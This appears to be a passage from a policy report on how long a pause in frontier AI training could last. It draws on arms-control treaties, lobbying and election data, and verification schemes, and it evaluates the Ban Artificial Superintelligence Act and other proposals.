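| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961 | All nuclear test explosions | Their own seismographs and air samples, with no inspections | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922–1936 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Reports on new ships, attachés and spies | Japan gave notice |
| New START, 2011–2026 | Long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites | It expired without a replacement |

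The **nuclear test moratorium** rested on parallel promises by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, which stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. By the end of the year it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

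The Soviet Union had clearly prepared to test while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere over the Pacific until April 1962. President Kennedy said the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. A developer that stockpiles chips during a pause would be preparing as the Soviet Union did.

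In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty is still in force. A pause on compute growth should likewise begin with what rivals can already see, such as very large data centers, instead of waiting for a way to check everything.

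The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also stopped most battleship construction for ten years. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so the countries managed without inspectors, although Japan and Italy understated the size of some smaller warships. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and navies raced to build them until a second treaty capped them in 1930. A limit on training runs could similarly push companies to compete in whatever it left out.

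Japan came to resent the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed it less warship tonnage than Britain or the United States. Both countries refused to grant it equality, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. A compute treaty that froze the present distribution of chips would give China, which has far fewer than the United States, a similar grievance.

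**New START** limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and the two countries carried out 328 before Covid-19 halted them in March 2020. Russia refused to let them restart in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep them. The limits had lasted almost six years after inspections stopped, probably because both countries could still watch missile silos and submarines from space, and neither gained much from a few more warheads.

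AI differs most on this last point. A country with 1,550 warheads can tolerate some cheating by a rival, because a few dozen hidden weapons would not decide a war. But one successful secret training run might give a country a decisive advantage, so a rival would have to discover it within weeks. Satellites can detect a large data center, but not what its chips are computing.

### Promises that depend on a rival's promise

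A company or country that doesn't want to be the only one restrained can promise to stop if others do. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing among frontier developers. If one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that company would pause and notify the others, which would stop related work. They would all resume once they had studied the danger and put safeguards in place. The arrangement could rely on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law. As of 2026, the companies were still pausing separately.

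OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, revives part of the idea. It proposes that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would be whether people can monitor the model well enough. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not yet specify the first threshold, the evidence needed to pass it, or who would review that evidence and could order a pause. OpenAI said its own pause put it at a disadvantage against competitors, which is why it wants common rules.

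Conditional promises have to be worded carefully, because two companies that each promise to be as cautious as the other can both keep their word by doing nothing. Anthropic's second commitment has some of this weakness. It applies only after every relevant competitor has adopted strong measures, so if each company waits for the others, none will adopt them.

A fixed trigger would let each developer sign early without being bound alone. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals concerned, had ratified it. A compute pause could begin on the day that developers with 90% of frontier training compute had signed, but any company with more than 10% could block it by refusing. A lower trigger would remove that veto but allow the pause to begin with a larger rival outside it. In the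 United States, the companies would also need the antitrust protection discussed earlier.

Naval treaties offer a model for responding to a rival outside the agreement. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to limit battleships to 35,000 tons, with an "escalator" clause in case another country exceeded the limit. In 1938, after Japan refused to disclose what it was building, they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan's new battleships were over 60,000 tons. A compute law could likewise let the cap rise to the level a rival had reached, but no higher, so that the pause would loosen by a measured amount instead of ending. An independent body should have to confirm the rival's training run first, because companies that want a higher cap could otherwise use rumors to justify one.

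### How rivals could check each other

Within one country, the easiest inspectors to introduce are probably evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Amodei reports that Anthropic has started working with some. They could see whether a training run had stopped, but a company that invited them in could also ask them to leave.

Under an agreement between countries, each government will worry that inspectors are spies. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit suggested a partial solution in which each advanced chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would keep a log of how it had trained the model, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to check the log. They could do this on computers that both sides trusted, so nobody would have to take a model out of the building.

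Inspectors could have a good chance of detecting a secret training run by checking a small random sample of registered chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,600 of them, which at the speed assumed earlier could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in nine months. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random during the run, they have a 96% chance of choosing at least one that took part, which is above the 81% needed in the harder version of the payoff example. But this only holds if the register is complete and the chips' records are hard to fake. Random checks of registered chips would never find a run on 10,600 unregistered ones, so inspectors would also have to trace chips from the factory and look for undeclared sites.

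Suspicion between the two governments makes agreement harder but not impossible. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. Cooperation with China on AI is at a much earlier stage. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents, which would help in a crisis but would not verify compliance with a pause.

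### How long the US lead would last

Without an agreement with China, a US pause can last about as long as the US lead, or longer if Americans are willing to fall behind. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The earlier estimates of how much time a US pause could gain are similar, at six to 12 months.

How quickly the lead disappears depends on the speed of both countries:

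months until the lead is gone = lead in months ÷ (rival's speed − own speed)

A speed of 1 is the normal pace of the US frontier. The results for a seven-month lead are:

| | China keeps going at full speed (1) | China slows to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **The US halts (0)** | 7 months | 12 months |
| **The US slows to half speed (0.5)** | 14 months | 70 months |

China might slow down because its developers learn from American models and papers, and would have less to copy. Its shortage of advanced chips could also hold it back. But it might speed up if it stole unused American algorithms or hired idle researchers. The difference between 14 and 70 months shows how much a slower US pace depends on whether China slows down too.

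Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is a good argument for slowing down by some months, but not for a unilateral halt of several years. It also applies to the country as a whole, not to each company. An American lab that stops alone can lose its place to another American lab long before any Chinese one catches up, so a national rule would remove much of the pressure even without a treaty.

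Estimates of the lead are uncertain because they usually compare released models, and companies in both countries may have better ones in private. Anyone who wants to resume training will quote the shortest estimate. A government planning a pause should therefore have an independent body publish its own estimate at regular intervals, starting before the pause. If someone suddenly claims that China has caught up, the government can then compare that claim with estimates that weren't produced for that debate.

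## Building support that outlasts lobbying

A claim that China has caught up can end a pause only if someone keeps pressing it on legislators. AI companies can pay people to do that every week, while most of the public has no one to respond for it. Yet some laws that hurt powerful industries have lasted, often because they gained defenders who would be worse off if the laws were repealed.

### Why ten firms can out-organize millions of households

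Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose that ending a pause would earn ten firms $1 billion each but cost 100 million households $200 each through a greater risk of accidents. The households would lose $20 billion, twice what the firms would gain. But if a firm can raise the chance of repeal by one percentage point for $5 million, it can expect a return of $10 million, twice what it spent. A household that values an evening of campaigning at $20 would have to lower the chance of repeal by ten percentage points to break even, which no household can do. Each household also benefits from the pause whether or not it helped defend it, so most leave the work to others.

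George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that companies often welcome regulation if they can shape it. He found that in the early 1930s, American states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railroads had less to fear from the competition. AI companies might similarly prefer a pause full of exemptions to an open fight over repeal, and those exemptions would erode the pause.

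Neither theory explains every case. In 1978 Congress deregulated air travel even though most large airlines opposed the change and its benefits were spread across millions of passengers.

### Reforms that created their own defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik compared what happened after several such victories. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top US income tax rate from 50% to 28% and closed many tax breaks to pay for it. No industry had built its business around a simpler tax code, so Congress met little resistance when it later raised rates and added new breaks. A 1996 law was supposed to wean farmers off subsidies, but it left the farm lobby intact. When crop prices fell, Congress sent emergency payments, and in 2002 it brought back subsidies tied to prices.

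Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, new airlines entered the market, and older ones invested heavily in hub airports. Soon, few airlines could have made money under the old rules. The 1990 limits on acid rain gave power companies tradable permits, and many companies planned their investments around the permits.

A compute pause looks more like the farm law. The same developers would remain, with the same reasons to want the pause lifted, and it would create few new businesses unless its designers arranged for that.

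In *Overcoming the Tragedy of Super Wicked Problems*, Levin, Cashore, Bernstein and Auld (2012) suggest asking of any climate policy what makes it hard to reverse from the start, what will deepen its support over time, and what will bring in new supporters. A modest rule that gains supporters may therefore achieve more than an ambitious one that doesn't last. This advice is harder to follow for AI, because the danger could arrive before a rule has had time to build support.

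Jordan and Moore's *Durable by Design?* (2020) follows three European Union policies, on biofuels, car emissions and emissions trading, and shows how difficult it is to plan for lasting support. The EU gave industry most of the early emissions permits for free, which made the trading system easier to accept, but it issued too many and their price fell almost to zero in 2007. Biofuel targets created committed defenders, but evidence then grew that some biofuels led farmers to clear forests elsewhere. When the European Commission proposed limiting crop-based fuels to 5% of transport energy, producers opposed this, and the EU settled on 7%. A pause could also create supporters who depend on it and may defend it even when the evidence turns against it.

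People who benefit from a policy also have to notice that they do. Canada returned most of the revenue from its consumer carbon charge to households as a rebate, but many people noticed the price of fuel more than the payment. The government dropped the charge in 2025, shortly before an election.

### What AI companies spend on politics

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

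These sums are a poor guide to how much opposition a binding limit would provoke, because they are tiny compared with what the companies have at stake. If a pause cost Anthropic just 1% of the value of its compute agreements (up to $517 billion, by an estimate Rosenbacke and colleagues cite), the loss of about $5.2 billion would pay for more than 170 years of lobbying by all three companies at the current rate. Anthropic's planned stock market listing would also give many more people a reason to oppose a long pause.

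The companies spend more on elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The two main networks disagree about regulation:

- Leading the Future wants light rules and a single federal framework that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* shows that it raised $80.8 million, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife.
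- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Its parent organization said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

Public First's money goes toward stronger safeguards, so it doesn't measure support for a pause. Groups without a company behind them have much less money. In July, Leading the Future held $31 million, almost 80 times as much as the Guardrails Alliance, a tech workers' group that wants stricter rules (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

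### How little the spending proves

A super PAC can make itself look powerful by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

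The most expensive AI contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an AI safety advocate as saying Bores was polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not get a friendlier candidate, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and supports a data center moratorium.

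In the general election, the most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

But these defeats don't prove that the money was useless or that it backfired. Democrats won both houses of Congress and took at least seven Republican Senate seats (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their ads. Money may also matter more when legislators write the details of a law and few voters are watching. New York's governor persuaded lawmakers to soften the RAISE Act's reporting duties and penalties before she signed it, and Leading the Future then supported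 the law, but that sequence alone doesn't show that the industry caused the changes.

### What voters want to stop

Seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data center in their own community, according to a spring 2026 Gallup survey reported in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In NBC's November exit poll, 56% of respondents said data centers had weighed heavily in their choice (Rike and Buchanan, *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, 2026). Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won governorships from Republicans in Ohio, Georgia and Texas (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026).

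The local ballot measures were just as one-sided. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) counts 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. These voters are a very small part of the national electorate, and they come from places where people already cared enough to force a vote.

Newsweek also rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day were AI "boosters". But Republicans tend to support data centers, so most defeated Republicans would probably have been boosters even if no voter had thought about AI.

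Polls on slowing AI itself also find majority support. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. That year the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll in which 64% said superhuman AI should be developed only once it is proven safe, or never. Neither poll shows how people would answer after months of advertisements about China and retirement savings, or how many would base their vote on the issue.

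### Would opponents of data centers defend a training limit?

Olson's argument helps explain why opposition to data centers is so strong. A few hundred families near a proposed site may face noise, higher bills and pressure on their water supply. They know each other and can see the building. A limit on training has no comparable local group to defend it.

Some of the anger seems to be about AI in general. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes local land-use fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life, and says they have blocked or delayed dozens of projects. If that is right, many of the same voters would support a limit on training. But 72% of respondents in the Gallup survey gave environmental or quality-of-life reasons, according to Slade and colleagues. A developer can address these concerns by paying for its own power or building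 elsewhere, while a training limit would do little about them. If the chips no longer used for training were used to serve customers, existing data centers would make as much noise as before.

Labor unions could oppose a pause. In Maryland, data centers have labor support, while environmentalists and community groups want more regulation (Willis and Wintrode, *Moore wanted to ‘supercharge’ Maryland data centers. Now he’s changing course*, 2026). Unions whose members build data centers would have a strong reason to fight a halt on construction, but much less reason to fight a cap on training runs if construction could continue.

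A training limit may also be less partisan than a construction halt. On Newsweek's scale, where 1 is an AI skeptic and 5 a booster, congressional Republicans average 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties are close on safety and regulation. Some Republicans who would reject a construction halt might therefore accept a cap on training. Fear of China could still unite opponents in both parties. Long and Webb quote Josh Gottheimer, who helps lead the House Democrats' AI commission, warning that a blanket data center moratorium would "hand AI over to China".

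Allying with the data center movement also has a drawback. IFP warns that a political backlash could produce broad bans on new data centers, which would slow AI research but also reduce the computing power available for useful work. A campaign that relied on local opponents might have to accept more economic harm than is needed to address the danger from training. Public anger at data centers is probably most useful for getting a limit adopted. Defending that limit for years would take people whose income or daily life depends on it.

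### Making repeal less valuable

| Arrangement | Effect on support | Cost in effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments for idle chips | Owners gain less from repeal | Makes stockpiling cheaper |
| Buying the chips | Former owners have less to fight for | Expensive; the government may want to use them |
| Exempting existing facilities | Their owners are protected from new competitors | Those sites can still train frontier models |
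| Allowing inference on existing models | Developers keep their income and customers keep the service | Pays for lobbying and for chips that can return to training |
| Work for auditors, insurers and safety researchers | Creates organized defenders | They may resist ending a pause that has done its job |

**Compensation** can make the problem worse if the government pays companies to hold capacity. In the earlier stockpiling example, if the government covered $20 million of the $30 million cost, a firm would stockpile at any chance of an early end above 10%, instead of 30%. Paying companies to give up capacity avoids this. Germany agreed in 2020 to pay two companies €4.35 billion in connection with closing their lignite power plants, and a demolished plant can't restart when politics changes. A government that bought chips could rent them out for medical research or other work unrelated to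 frontier training, but it would have to resist using them for its own frontier project. It should also pay only for chips ordered before it announced the pause, or companies would buy more in order to sell them.

**Exempting existing facilities** would win over the owners who could do the most damage to a pause, since a shortage of new sites makes old ones more valuable. The US Clean Air Act shows the drawback. It spared many existing coal plants from the strictest standards for new ones, and owners kept some of them running for decades. An exemption would undermine a limit on training even more, because at the chip speed assumed earlier, an existing site with 100,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days. The exemption makes sense only if it covers the building and its work for customers, and a separate cap still applies to training there.

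Allowing inference is the cheapest concession, because customers pay for it instead of taxpayers. It may also persuade some of those customers to support the pause. However, compute floors leave the same companies in control of the same chips, and their profits from old models could fund a campaign to resume training new ones.

Auditors, insurers and safety researchers could give a pause the organized support that the public does not. Auditing firms would hire staff and build tools to check compute use, and safety researchers would receive chips and salaries that might disappear after a repeal. These groups would still be small compared with the AI industry, and some would depend on it for fees. An auditor that a developer can replace has a reason to go easy on it, so the regulator should assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers. Insurers would be less reliable allies because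 they earn premiums by covering risks they can price, so they might prefer well-monitored training to none. They are more likely to defend inspections and incident reports, which help them set premiums, than the pause itself.

Lawmakers could also require future compute contracts to let buyers postpone payments during a legally required pause. Developers would then lose less from a pause, although chip suppliers and their lenders would lose more and might lobby against it in the developers' place. But lenders who know they could wait years for repayment would probably finance fewer speculative data centers, so fewer owners of idle capacity would push to end the pause early.

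## Testing whether a proposed pause would last

Seven questions cover most of the ways a pause can end early. The second, third and fourth should be answerable from the text of a bill, while the others require some knowledge of the industry and its rivals.

1. What does the pause limit, and how fast does the limit erode? A fixed compute ceiling gets looser as algorithms improve, so somebody needs the power to lower it.
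2. Who can end it alone? Two bodies that answer to the same party may count as little more than one.
3. What happens if nobody acts? The limit can continue, loosen or expire.
4. What counts as success? A useful test is one that developers could fail.
5. What are rivals doing? They may be inside the pause, slowly catching up or about to overtake.
6. Who gains from keeping it? The answer should name groups that would still pay to defend it in its third year.
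7. Do breaches show? If outsiders can't see cheating, mere suspicion may be enough to end the pause.

A pause can fail because of one bad answer, so adding up the good answers would be a mistake. The Amazon soy pact had excellent monitoring, but it collapsed because any trader could leave.

### How yearly risks add up

The figures here are illustrative. They show how risks combine, not how likely any real pause is to last.

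If the chance of reversal is 10% a year, a pause has a 59% chance of lasting five years (0.9⁵). At 40% a year, it has only an 8% chance. For a pause to have an 80% chance of lasting five years, the yearly chance of reversal must be below about 4.4%.

The risk of reversal is rarely the same every year. If it is 10% in an ordinary year and 50% in a year when the government changes, a four-year pause with one change of government has a 36% chance of lasting. That one year adds more risk than the other three combined. The starting date therefore matters, because a two-year pause has an 81% chance of lasting if both years are ordinary but only 45% if a new government takes over in one of them. If both parties support the pause, an election may add little risk.

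Requiring a second body to agree before a pause ends can make the pause much more likely to last. Suppose a regulator and a legislature each have a 40% chance of being willing to end the pause in any given year. If the regulator can act alone, the pause has an 8% chance of lasting five years. If both must agree and they decide independently, the yearly risk of reversal falls to 16% (0.4 × 0.4) and the chance of lasting five years rises to 42%.

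The gain shrinks when both bodies answer to the same party. Suppose the party leadership decides for both in some years, and it too favors ending the pause 40% of the time.

| Share of years in which the party decides for both | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 42% |
| A quarter | 22% | 29% |
| Half | 28% | 19% |
| All | 40% | 8% |

When the party decides in half of all years, the second body has already lost about two-thirds of its value.

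These percentages cover only whether the limit stays in force. If a pause has a 59% chance of being in force after five years, and a 50% chance of still binding anyone if it is, the chance that it survives as both in force and binding is about 30%.

Most people who use this arithmetic will be unsure what yearly risk of reversal to assume. Someone who thinks 10% and 40% are equally likely should average the two five-year survival rates, which gives a 33% chance that the pause lasts. Averaging the risks first, to 25%, gives 24%, which is too low. If the pause lasts two years under real pressure, the chance that its yearly risk is 10% rather than 40% rises from 50% to 69%.

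### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced this bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban would cover any system that beats humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The pause would cover systems trained using 10²⁵ or more operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

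After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department would also work with the State Department to seek international agreements. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

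The compute threshold would go out of date quickly. At the chip speed assumed earlier, about 1,060 chips could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in nine months. At the rates of algorithmic progress given earlier, a run just below the threshold would match Grok 4's training run within about one to three and a half years. Staffing a new agency can take as long. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and didn't have a Senate-confirmed director until two years after that.

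The bill also has a ban that doesn't depend on compute. According to Reason's critical analysis, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to hack into computers, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

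Better algorithms would not weaken a ban based on an AI system's traits, but the bill's ban may be too broad to last. When announcing the bill, its sponsors said models can already hack into computers and automate research. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. If courts read the bill literally, customers would lose existing products. ITIF (2026), a think tank that opposes the bill, stresses the medical and economic benefits people would lose. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI. But if prosecutors had to ignore widely used products to make that true, the law would be weakened from the day it took effect.

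The condition for ending the pause has the same weakness as the one for virus research. A president could end the pause sooner by filling the posts quickly and having the department issue weak rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

The sponsors have also described how the pause would end in different ways. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, mentions only a regulator that has established safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, also requires model review processes. Courts would go by the enacted text, but the Texas permit freeze shows the risk of letting officials choose between wordings.

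Two other bills give Congress more control over the ending. The earlier Sanders bill would pause construction until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, defines advanced AI by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Adopting a different definition would require both a rule from the energy secretary and approval by Congress, according to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket. If the superintelligence bill likewise required Congress to approve the new department's rules before the pause ended, the department and Congress would both have to agree. That protection would be strongest while different parties held Congress and the White House, as they will from January 2027.

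Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it faced long odds in a Republican Congress. It will expire with that Congress in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who could veto it, said in the week of its introduction that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar now favors a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. He would keep that limit "until we have better control on the situation", which is a reasonable aim but does not yet provide a test for when to lift the limit.

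### Four proposals compared

The table applies the seven questions to the superintelligence bill, New York's moratorium, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and the waiting period that Amodei wants written into law.

| Question | New York's moratorium | Superintelligence bill | Draft treaty | Statutory waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited, and how fast does it erode? | New hyperscale data centers; slowly, though builders can go elsewhere | Training from 10²⁵ FLOP, quickly; AI with listed traits, slowly | Training, chips and research; slowly if the research limits hold | Use of a new model to build the next; slowly, unless companies relabel upgrades |
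| Who can end it alone? | The governor | The department can end the pause, but not the permanent ban | The US or China, in effect, by leaving | Nobody, if the agency cannot grant exemptions |
| What if nobody acts? | It ends in July 2027 | It continues | It continues | The rule continues, but each wait ends after 60 to 90 days |
| What counts as success? | Permanent state rules | A staffed department with rules | AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk | For each model, only the passing of time |
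| What are rivals doing? | Other states can build | Other countries can train | The main rivals have signed | Other countries can train, but gain little time |
| Who gains from keeping it? | Residents near planned sites | Department staff, and perhaps companies with charters | Safety researchers and inspectors | Evaluators, and perhaps the leading labs |
| Do breaches show? | Yes | Large runs mostly; traits only after testing | Large sites do; research does so poorly | Mainly to people inside the company |
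| Most likely early end | Lapse | Officials declare success too soon | Withdrawal | Erosion |

New York's moratorium may well give the state time to write permanent rules, if that is its aim. Dalban reports that many upstate residents and environmental advocates want the governor to sign the stricter bill. But the moratorium would do almost nothing to limit the world's AI compute, however long it lasted.

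The draft treaty would bind both the United States and China, so readers who think rivals are the main threat to a pause will rank it first, though those who worry more about withdrawal could rank it last. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher concedes that inspectors would have trouble telling benign AI work from dangerous work, and considers penalties ranging from sanctions to destroying infrastructure. A threat to destroy data centers could deter a small country from cheating, but either superpower might doubt that the other would risk war to carry it out.

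The case for the waiting period rests largely on its low cost to industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who head three rival AI companies, publicly supported Amodei's September call for a coordinated slowdown, according to AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). But supporting a slowdown in general is easier than defending a specific rule. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the company's own 14-day wait and training delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors didn't expect a short delay to do serious damage.

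The waiting period may also look durable only because it has so little effect. The earlier forecasts give a delay of roughly four months for a 60–90 day wait and about a year for a 15% cap on research compute, though for different milestones. If those delays are comparable, a cap with a 30% chance of lasting would gain slightly more time on average than a wait with an 80% chance (3.6 months against 3.2). A cap that ended early would also gain some time, unless the overhang canceled it out.

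### Early signs of failure

Exemptions are often the easiest sign of a weakening pause to track, because officials usually have to write them down. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes how supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws renamed it a "temporary pause", added exceptions and cut its original ten-year term before the Senate removed it from the 2025 budget bill. That moratorium would have restricted states, not companies, but negotiators could weaken a compute pause in the same way. If an exemption covered 2% of training compute and its share doubled every year, it would cover 64% after five years.

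Lapses in enforcement are harder to recognize. A year without penalties could mean that every company complied or that nobody checked, so the number of inspections matters as much as the number of violations. In Texas, it was campaigners who reported that permitting had continued during the freeze.

Auditors can find stockpiled chips by comparing deliveries with use. If a data center is full of new chips but draws little power, its operator is probably holding them for later. If lenders start offering better terms to developers that could resume training quickly, that may also be a sign that they expect the pause to end.

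Vacant posts at the regulator can weaken a pause without any change in the law. Under the superintelligence bill, vacancies would be a confusing sign of whether the pause would last, because they would extend it legally but leave fewer people to enforce it, which could make it easier to break.

A candidate's promise to "review" the limit, or the choice of a known opponent of the limit to run the agency, can suggest that repeal will follow an election. Developers may respond by stockpiling before anyone votes, which makes repeal more likely.

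Each sign can have an innocent explanation, but it should still change a forecast. Suppose a pause has a 10% chance of ending early within a year, and a sign is three times as common before an early end as otherwise. Seeing that sign raises the chance to 25%, and a second, independent one raises it to 50%. In practice the signs tend to appear together, because a government hostile to the pause may both leave posts vacant and stop inspections, so seeing two should raise the chance to less than 50%. The law could require an outside auditor to publish figures on exemptions, inspections, idle chips and vacancies every three months, because a regulator that is losing staff may not promptly report it.
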